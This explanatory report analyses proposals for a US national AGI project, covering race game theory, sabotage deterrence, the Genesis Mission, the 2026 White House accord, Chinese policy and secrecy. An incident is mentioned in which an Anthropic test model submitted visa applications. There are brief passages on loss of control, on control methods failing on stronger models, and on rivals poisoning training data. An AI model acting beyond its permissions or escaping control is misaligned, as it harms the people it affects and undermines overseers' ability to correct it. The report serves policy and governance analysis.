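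*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case wide use would matter more than being first. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The models on sale in late 2026 look more like electricity than the bomb, since customers in many industries use the same model for different purposes. A model that could do AI research unaided and greatly improve its successors within months would be more like the bomb. So Tabarrok may be right about AGI and Aschenbrenner about what comes after it. A government that waited to find out which kind of technology it had might find that other companies and countries already had it too.

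### Why a race might defeat itself

In their paper, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford ask what else would follow from the two beliefs that lead people to want a race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival.

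If both are true, China ought to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using conventional weapons or cyberattacks to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this conclusion. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. China might not know how far the project had got, but its construction, electricity use and researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

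Spying makes this worse. If China can steal the research, it keeps up using work the United States paid for. If security is good enough to prevent theft, China's main remaining option is force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the players who were behind regularly went to war with the leader.

A second danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is more likely if AGI really would give a decisive advantage, though they don't estimate how likely. Slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so an advantage over every army and every other AI system would require very fast improvement. A method that controlled one model might then fail on a far stronger one a few months later, with little time to invent another.

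A project could avoid both of these and still damage the country that built it. Whoever commanded a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could also use it at home, which would make a coup far easier. Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives therefore also applies to his own proposal. He relies on courts, Congress and the officer corps to restrain a government that has superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could restrain that much power, and they expect a project run quickly and in secret to leave no time to design better institutions.

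The argument assumes that officials are certain of both beliefs, but real officials would have doubts. A government that saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would be decisive might well spend 0.4 per cent of GDP on developing it as insurance, but it would need to be much surer before it bombed a nuclear power. A race could therefore go on for years without any government becoming confident enough to fight over it. This makes war less likely than the argument suggests, but it doesn't reduce the danger of a coup or of losing control of the AI.

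### When racing is the best reply

People who think a race is inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, where each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table uses their numbers, with the American payoff first in each pair. (Their own printed table has the payoffs in the two uneven cells the other way round, which contradicts their description of the game.)

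| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing only if China is also racing. In that case, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, because even an unopposed race could end in war, a coup or loss of control.

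American officials could not be sure what China was doing. If they give a probability *p* to China holding back, then holding back themselves is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe a treaty could work with rather imperfect inspections.

This conclusion depends on valuing an unopposed win at 2, however. If officials valued it at 9, they would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that China would hold back before they did so themselves. If they valued it above 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has measured these payoffs. Much of the dispute with Aschenbrenner is about this number. He thinks a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety and then set the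 terms for everyone else, which would make winning very valuable.

Rendall and colleagues find gaps in his plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States had finished, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

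A state can also race rationally while accepting a risk of human extinction. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American officials estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider these outcomes equally bad, so they build it. If inspections could cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, they would not.

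Announcing a national project could also lead China to race, because Chinese officials who had expected the Americans to hold back would become less sure of it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If they are right, an American crash programme intended to win a race with China might start one. Their evidence is mostly China's public statements and actions, so it can't rule out a hidden effort.

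*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This isn't fully independent support, because the philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one with Rendall.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict more specifically that China would not wait for an American project to succeed. They picture the project in a desert compound that satellites could easily see and missiles could reach, with requisitioned chips and many researchers who are Chinese nationals. This part of their criticism applies more to Aschenbrenner's secure location than to anything the Commission proposed.

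*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a rival would respond to an AGI project in escalating stages. Its intelligence services would first spy on the project, which might require only a flaw in the researchers' phones or messaging software. They would then sabotage it covertly. An insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. Training is unpredictable enough that the engineers might blame bad luck. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

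*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that burying data centres wouldn't protect an AI project from sabotage by rival states. Construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, while spies and hackers could still get in. The paper concludes that any state that tries to monopolise superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading powers. It also says this deterrence would need maintaining, and recommends that governments agree on what each level of attack means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbots.

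The history is less encouraging than they suggest. They mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Governments have been bolder with countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. But an attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

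Sabotage might also not work. Stuxnet slowed Iran's enrichment but did not end it. Labs save copies of a model as they train it, so hackers who ruined one run might delay the project by only a few weeks.

Barnett and Scher are more worried about stability. The threat holds only if each side can see the other's progress and attack its project. The labs' security must therefore let foreign intelligence services in while keeping terrorists and other criminals away from the models. That may be possible while training needs many thousands of chips in one place, but would become harder if smaller or scattered sites were enough.

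Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that once a project can resist hackers and other quiet sabotage, its rivals can threaten it only with missiles, which is dangerously unstable. A missile strike on a training run would probably start a war, while a hack need not. A government that followed Aschenbrenner's advice and locked down its labs would create this situation.

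Another weakness of the Cold War comparison is that a missile launch was hard to mistake for anything else, while a training run that leads to superintelligence might look from outside like one that leads to a better coding assistant. A rival would have to decide in advance which it was seeing. Anyone planning a national project should therefore expect sabotage, but governments can't count on it to keep superintelligence from being built.

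### Seven ways for a national project to fail

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. They think the US government is likely to attempt a national project, but that the project would be "unlikely to succeed at its stated goals". In their scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, tries to stop other countries from advancing, and uses AI to speed up AI research until it has a decisive military advantage.

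They list seven ways this could go wrong. China could overtake the United States, or terrorists could get hold of dangerous models. The race could lead to war. The country could run out of compute, or the current approach to AI could stop short of human-level intelligence. The project could build a system whose goals differ from its makers' and lose control of it. It could build superintelligence and find that other countries' nuclear deterrents still worked. Somebody could use the system to seize power, or the government could be too afraid of abuse to use it at all.

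The project has to avoid every one of these. If it had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, and the chances were independent, it would still fail slightly more often than it succeeded. Barnett and Scher give no such figures, and the chances are surely linked, since the hurry that helps a project stay ahead of China makes it more likely to lose control. They do rate the risks of four possible futures:

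| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies lead | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rivals threaten sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| International "off switch" and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

These ratings come from two people who favour a halt, so it's unsurprising that a halt does best. The top two rows are more useful to compare, because the raters favour neither option. They expect a national project to reduce misuse, since one organisation can guard its models and apply safeguards more easily than many can. They think it would do no better on loss of control and would increase the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. A reader who worries most about bioterrorism could prefer the national project based on the same ratings.

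They concede that a government project would have one other advantage. If its leaders found the work too dangerous, they would have only one programme to stop, and they could then use it to design the technology for enforcing a halt. Few leaders would do this while they still believed that China was close behind.

### Other kinds of public project

The open, civilian programme that Chessen and Martell propose would answer some of these objections. An agency that published its plans and spent much of its money on spreading AI through the economy would probably alarm China less than a guarded compound would, and Congress could oversee it more easily. But an open programme can still be a race, as Apollo was. If the agency announced that it meant to reach superintelligence first, China would have much the same reasons to interfere, and the published plans would help it choose targets.

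Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, suggested in 2025 that private companies should build AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to investors anywhere in the world. He argues that this model, which he calls open global investment, would include more of the world than a national project and would be quicker to set up than an international laboratory, because companies, stock markets and property law already exist. In the game above, it would raise China's payoff from an American success, so China would have less reason to race or commit sabotage.

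A Chinese shareholder would own part of a company whose chips and staff were in the United States and subject to its courts, so the US government could seize the company or freeze the shares. Investors would have most reason to fear this when superintelligence was close, which is also when a shared stake would do the most good.

In a *Politico* article of May 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The government would bring the leading labs together to share their plans in confidence, work jointly on controlling their models, and test the riskiest ones in government data centres with no internet connection. This would give officials a large role in frontier AI without making speed the aim. It would also leave the government with secure data centres and a working relationship with the best researchers, which is much of what it would need to start racing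 to build AGI later.

Rivals might not believe such a project was only about safety, either. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States and China do safety research together so that whichever country reaches superintelligence first is more likely to know how to control it. They think this could succeed even if arms-control treaties fail. Joint research would be hard to combine with Hammond's plan, because Chinese scientists would need to see at least some of what happened inside the sealed data centres.

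## What have governments done so far?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly taken charge of building AGI. Both governments were mostly customers of their countries' AI companies, though they also did some coordinating. American officials had nevertheless called one of their programmes a Manhattan Project.

### The Genesis Mission

Energy Secretary Chris Wright made his "Manhattan Project 2" remark in February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge, the wartime uranium site that is now a national laboratory. About a thousand scientists at nine national laboratories were testing OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own research problems, so the Energy Department was involved as a customer. The comparison became official on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed the order published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which calls for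 an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of his administration also compared the mission to Apollo.

The mission's purpose is to speed up science. Trump told the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computers to the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train "scientific foundation models", large models that learn from the data of a field such as biology and that others can adapt to particular tasks. They would also build AI agents to test hypotheses, sometimes in robotic laboratories. The secretary had 60 days to list at least twenty problems for the platform and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate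 it on one of them.

The US government trains AI models under the Genesis Mission, but they are specialised scientific models. The mission's researchers depend on companies for general-purpose AI. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), grant-holders can use advanced models that industry partners supply. The Department of Energy is also releasing models with open weights, which anyone can download. A government trying to reach AGI before China would be unlikely to release its weights.

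The order allows for a larger project. Trump promised a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and asked for computers that could support large-scale training. A later administration could try to train a general model on the same platform, though it would need much more money.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists problems as varied as childhood cancer, the electricity grid, old telescope data and the certification of parts for nuclear weapons. Officials also want to use AI to help develop a quantum computer, the reverse of the claim that AGI would need one. Because it has so many aims, the mission resembles the energy research of the 1970s more than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program.

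The first competition for research money offered $293 million, according to MeriTalk, much less than the $5 billion in the announcement. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute every six days in the first half of 2026. In July the Energy Department chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. The department could still cancel any of these awards during negotiations, but by October it counted 297 projects in the mission's first year.

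Japan became the first foreign partner, in an arrangement worth $1 billion. The Manhattan Project was secret even though British scientists worked at Los Alamos, so having a foreign partner doesn't make a project open.

The government started the Genesis Mission, but the mission lacks the other two features in Berg and Ho's definition of a national project. Officials have not pooled the companies' chips. The $5 billion is about 0.016 per cent of GDP, so even if the agencies spent it all in one year, it would be about one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. On its official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says America is in a "race for Super Intelligence", but it calls Genesis an "SI-for-Science" initiative. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI, so the race it describes may only be a race in AI.

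### Testing models before release

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for checking frontier labs' new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, would use classified tests to decide whether a model was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer would jointly choose those partners, partly so that critical infrastructure operators could strengthen their defences first.

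A company can decline to take part. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days' access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the final version, while Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it more cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

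The scheme gives officials no say over what a lab trains, because they see a model only when it is nearly ready for release. But it does give the NSA its own measure of how dangerous each new model is, so officials would no longer have to rely entirely on the companies for that information. This could matter later, since Aschenbrenner expects a government takeover to begin when officials become frightened by what the models can do.

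The armed forces, meanwhile, are buying AI from companies. In May 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) announced agreements with eight of them to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The military can therefore use AI in secret without running a laboratory to build it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

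On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies are supposed to set up:

1. Engineers monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, watching especially for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
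2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government does not appoint the auditors, and the companies have not agreed on a common testing method.

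Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses in the world, did not sign the accord, although RedState (2026) lists Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella among the guests at the summit. Even if Trump had wanted to use the accord as a first step towards pooling American compute, much of it would have been missing.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Jay Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate federal agencies and consult groups including AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Groves, by contrast, could buy land and commission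 factories. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force will not be an AI research laboratory.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents. The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

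The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". The accord includes no legal penalties, though Ferguson's commission can already investigate companies that deceive consumers.

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories. The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these deadlines is for building anything. Officials repeated their view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The government was assessing discoveries that companies had already made, whereas in the Manhattan Project the Army set the tasks.

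The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its members will coordinate cases against people who misuse AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche's promise that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", which is close to an official statement that companies will go on building the models.

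The Force could still grow into a national project. Its chairman oversees the intelligence agencies and one of his deputies runs military research, so they would be natural choices to lead it. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high". But as of December 2026, he had no authority over what frontier labs trained or when.

### Should the public own part of the labs?

A government can also gain influence over a company by buying part of it. Trump has expressed interest in meeting AI executives to discuss federal stakes in their companies, according to an unsigned article on puresource-news. This is weak evidence, even for the claim that he wanted the talks.

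His administration has made such deals in other industries. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants the company had already been awarded but not yet paid. It did not take a seat on the board and gained little control over the company. Two months earlier, it had approved a Japanese firm's purchase of US Steel in return for a "golden share", which required almost no investment but lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures and a move of the headquarters.

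If the government took a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic on the same terms as its stake in Intel, the executives would remain in charge. A golden share that covered model releases or the start of very large training runs would let the president stop a lab's most important projects without buying the company, but he still couldn't make its researchers build what he wanted.

Calls from the left to nationalise the labs have more to do with private power. The worry is that if a few companies come to do much of the world's work with AI, their owners will make decisions for everyone else and collect most of the profit. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal made a milder proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). The government would have its own computing capacity, models and expert staff, so that it didn't depend on a handful of firms, and it would regulate those firms as well. The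 state would be far more involved in training AI than it is under the Genesis Mission, but the labs would stay privately owned.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, opposes public ownership. One difficulty is that the government would own shares in companies it also oversees. If it owned a tenth of OpenAI, it would profit when OpenAI beat Anthropic, while its officials tested both companies' models and awarded both military contracts. Anthropic might then hesitate to report an embarrassing incident to a part-owner of its rival. The government could buy equal stakes in every lab to avoid favouring one, but it would still lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model.

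Supporters of public ownership might reply that private owners have the same motive to ignore danger, and voters can't remove them. This is a fair answer to people who trust the companies to police themselves, but a much weaker one to people who prefer an independent regulator.

The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 probably won't settle whether the United States runs a Manhattan Project for AGI. Democrats won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to an early count in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Winning every race that was then undecided would give them 56 and 277, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a presidential veto, so they couldn't nationalise a lab against Trump's wishes without Republican votes. Trump would need Democratic votes to get new money for a national project,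 and the Genesis Mission already depends on what Congress appropriates each year.

Investigations are more likely than either. Novak and Engadget both expect the new majorities to look into the AI companies' dealings with the administration. Both outlets are openly hostile to Trump, but committees often investigate a president after the other party wins control of them. Hearings could make executives more cautious about partnering closely with the White House and reveal more about the military contracts.

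### Is China directing an AGI programme?

People who believe that Beijing is racing to AGI often cite an April 2023 Politburo meeting, held five months after the release of ChatGPT. At the meeting, China's top leaders called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. The leaders might have been setting a goal of human-level AI or simply telling officials to support Chinese versions of ChatGPT.

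Xi Jinping's instructions to a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 are ambiguous in another way. He called for using the "new whole-nation system", the Communist Party's name for concentrating the country's resources on a strategic task. China built its atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and first satellite under the older whole-nation system in the 1960s and 1970s. But Xi also said that AI work should be oriented towards applications, which suggests using AI in places like factories and hospitals more than racing to build superintelligence.

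China's detailed plans are mostly about getting AI widely used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The policy set adoption targets for AI agents and intelligent devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but no target date for AGI. Two months later, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" in chips, machine tools, basic software and several other fields. That is the language of a crash programme, but the list did not include AI itself, which the Committee wanted to spread throughout the economy.

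In *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND found that the state supports every layer of the industry, from chips and data centres to applications, largely in the hope of economic growth. A government can do all that without having one AGI project or choosing one lab to lead it.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology take AGI more seriously as an official Chinese aim. In a 2025 study of Wuhan with Daniel Chou, they argued that state-backed institutes there were looking for a path to AGI that did not depend on large language models. The institutes' researchers want AI to learn by acting in the physical and social world, and they can try this in the city. If this approach worked, foreign analysts who watched only for huge training clusters might miss it.

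Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has asked for something much like a Manhattan Project. In March 2023, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he proposed that the country give AGI the same strategic importance it once gave to developing nuclear weapons and its first satellite. His proposal suggests that China didn't yet have a national AGI project, or at least not one he considered large enough.

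Much of China's stated ambition to build AGI comes from companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is his goal, and his hedge fund paid for the company's early work. Alibaba, which also says it is pursuing AGI, announced in February 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The state had set up a national AI investment fund a month earlier with about 60 billion yuan. That fund is only part of the state's support, but the difference in size makes it hard to describe Alibaba as merely a contractor for a government programme.

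Beijing has ways to control these companies without owning them. Liang and other technology executives attended a meeting with Xi in February 2025, and soon afterwards the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. With this kind of power, the party could probably merge rival labs faster than an American president could. China's published plans are therefore better evidence of what it is doing now than of what it would do if its leaders decided that AGI was close. Current evidence suggests that Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, but also supports several kinds of AGI research.

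### Forecasts of a US project

In January 2025, users of Manifold, a prediction site where people mostly bet play money, put the chance of a US Manhattan Project for AGI at 35 per cent. This was two months after the Commission recommended one, and before the Genesis Mission and the accord. Aschenbrenner, Barnett and Scher all expect an attempt.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is more detailed and therefore easier to check. In it, China has its leading companies share their research by mid-2026 and sends most of its new AI chips to one guarded site beside a nuclear power station. By December 2026 there was no public sign of this. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American president gives the leading lab most of its weaker rivals' compute. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered the scenario as one plausible course of events, so a missed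 date doesn't refute all of it, but it does suggest that governments have moved more slowly than in the scenario.

The odds also depend heavily on what counts as a project. If the definition requires only a federal AI programme that the president compares to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission met it in November 2025. If it requires all three of Berg and Ho's features, nothing has met it yet, and the Trump administration's preference for voluntary agreements makes a project before the end of 2027 look less likely than it did in January 2025. That preference could change quickly after an AI attack on a power grid, or if officials found that China had stolen a leading model. If Clayton uses the Force's proposals, due by February 2027, to ask for a budget to train models or for authority over the companies' chips, the odds should rise a good deal. A request for more audits should hardly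 change them.

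## Could such a project be kept secret?

A secret AGI project would have to hide its existence, its results and its model weights. A government can lose one of these secrets and keep the others. A newspaper might find out that a classified programme exists without learning how good its model is. A researcher might describe a new training method to a friend at another lab while the weights stay secure. A spy might copy the weights of a model that the public has never heard of.

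Results and methods are probably the hardest to protect. Model weights can sit on a few guarded servers, but algorithmic insights are also in code, documents and people's heads, and a RAND study notes that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND estimates that better algorithms are worth roughly a threefold increase in compute every year. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of them could get about nine times as much out of the same chips.

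Sometimes a rival only needs to know that a method works. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published its training method.

### Who was kept in the dark in 1945

In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and most complied. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), has described some of the slips. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico and named Oppenheimer as its head. Groves looked into having the reporter drafted until he learned that the man was in his sixties. During the war, Army investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which project information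 had reached unauthorized people. Even so, most Americans first heard of the project on the day Hiroshima was bombed.

The Soviet government knew about the Manhattan Project long before it was made public. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Soviet intelligence already had British documents on the subject. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, passed on information about the plutonium bomb. Neither knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin hardly reacted. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy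 of the American plutonium bomb.

The US government gave away other information itself. Five days after Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. According to the historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes, the report showed the Soviets how large the effort had been and gave clues about which methods worked and, through its omissions, which had probably failed. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of the problems in separating uranium. Spies had supplied the design of a bomb, but thousands of newly drafted engineers and workers also needed an introduction to the field, which the published report provided.

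### A weapons programme that stayed hidden for longer

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and soon afterwards greatly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. By most estimates the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence agencies were suspicious, but Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

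The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a large staff does not necessarily give a project away, but biological weapons were easier to hide than an AGI project would be. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, the buildings need no unusual amount of electricity, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. Soviet scientists also could not talk to a free press or leave for a better-paid job at a competitor.

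### What an AGI project would expose

Only a few suppliers would hold records of the project's chip purchases, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips and three firms make the fast memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace most of the rest too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though a cluster of a million chips would still be very large. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to the buildings that house them.

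Electricity use would be another sign of the project. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a government could run such a cluster off the grid. A site using several gigawatts would need ten or more such reactors.

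Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is easy to recognise at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large water-cooled equipment, usually with cooling towers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a tower on a building this small would look odd from above. A cluster with a tenth as many chips could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

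People who lose their land to a secret site may also complain. In 2022 three villagers in Sichuan wrote to Chinese officials asking why the government was evicting them, and officials replied that it was a "state secret". According to OODA Loop's *As arms agreements fray, China secretly expands its nuclear weapons infrastructure*, CNN later used satellite images to show that nuclear weapons facilities had replaced the village. The public didn't learn this for more than three years, although foreign intelligence services may have known sooner.

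Many people would know at least part of an AGI project's secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. If AI could do more of the engineering, the project would need fewer people and leaks would be less likely. But if a few dozen well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, others in the field would notice, just as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

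The money would also be hard to hide. Congress can fund secret programmes through classified parts of the defence budget, but a sprint on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost $122 billion in its most expensive year, more than the entire US intelligence budget in 2024, which was about $106 billion.

### Published estimates of detection

Most research on finding hidden AI projects is about enforcing a treaty. Treaty inspectors could enter buildings and interview staff, but without a treaty, a foreign government has to rely on satellites, spies, hacking and public records. A secret project is therefore less likely to be detected when no treaty covers it.

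One of the few measured results comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Relying on this test, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out a hidden site with even 100,000 H100s, though they think it would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

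An analyst who recognises a data centre must also work out what it is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. American officials have also identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines, which have a similar steady demand for power. An analyst looking for a secret AGI project would have to rule out most of these sites.

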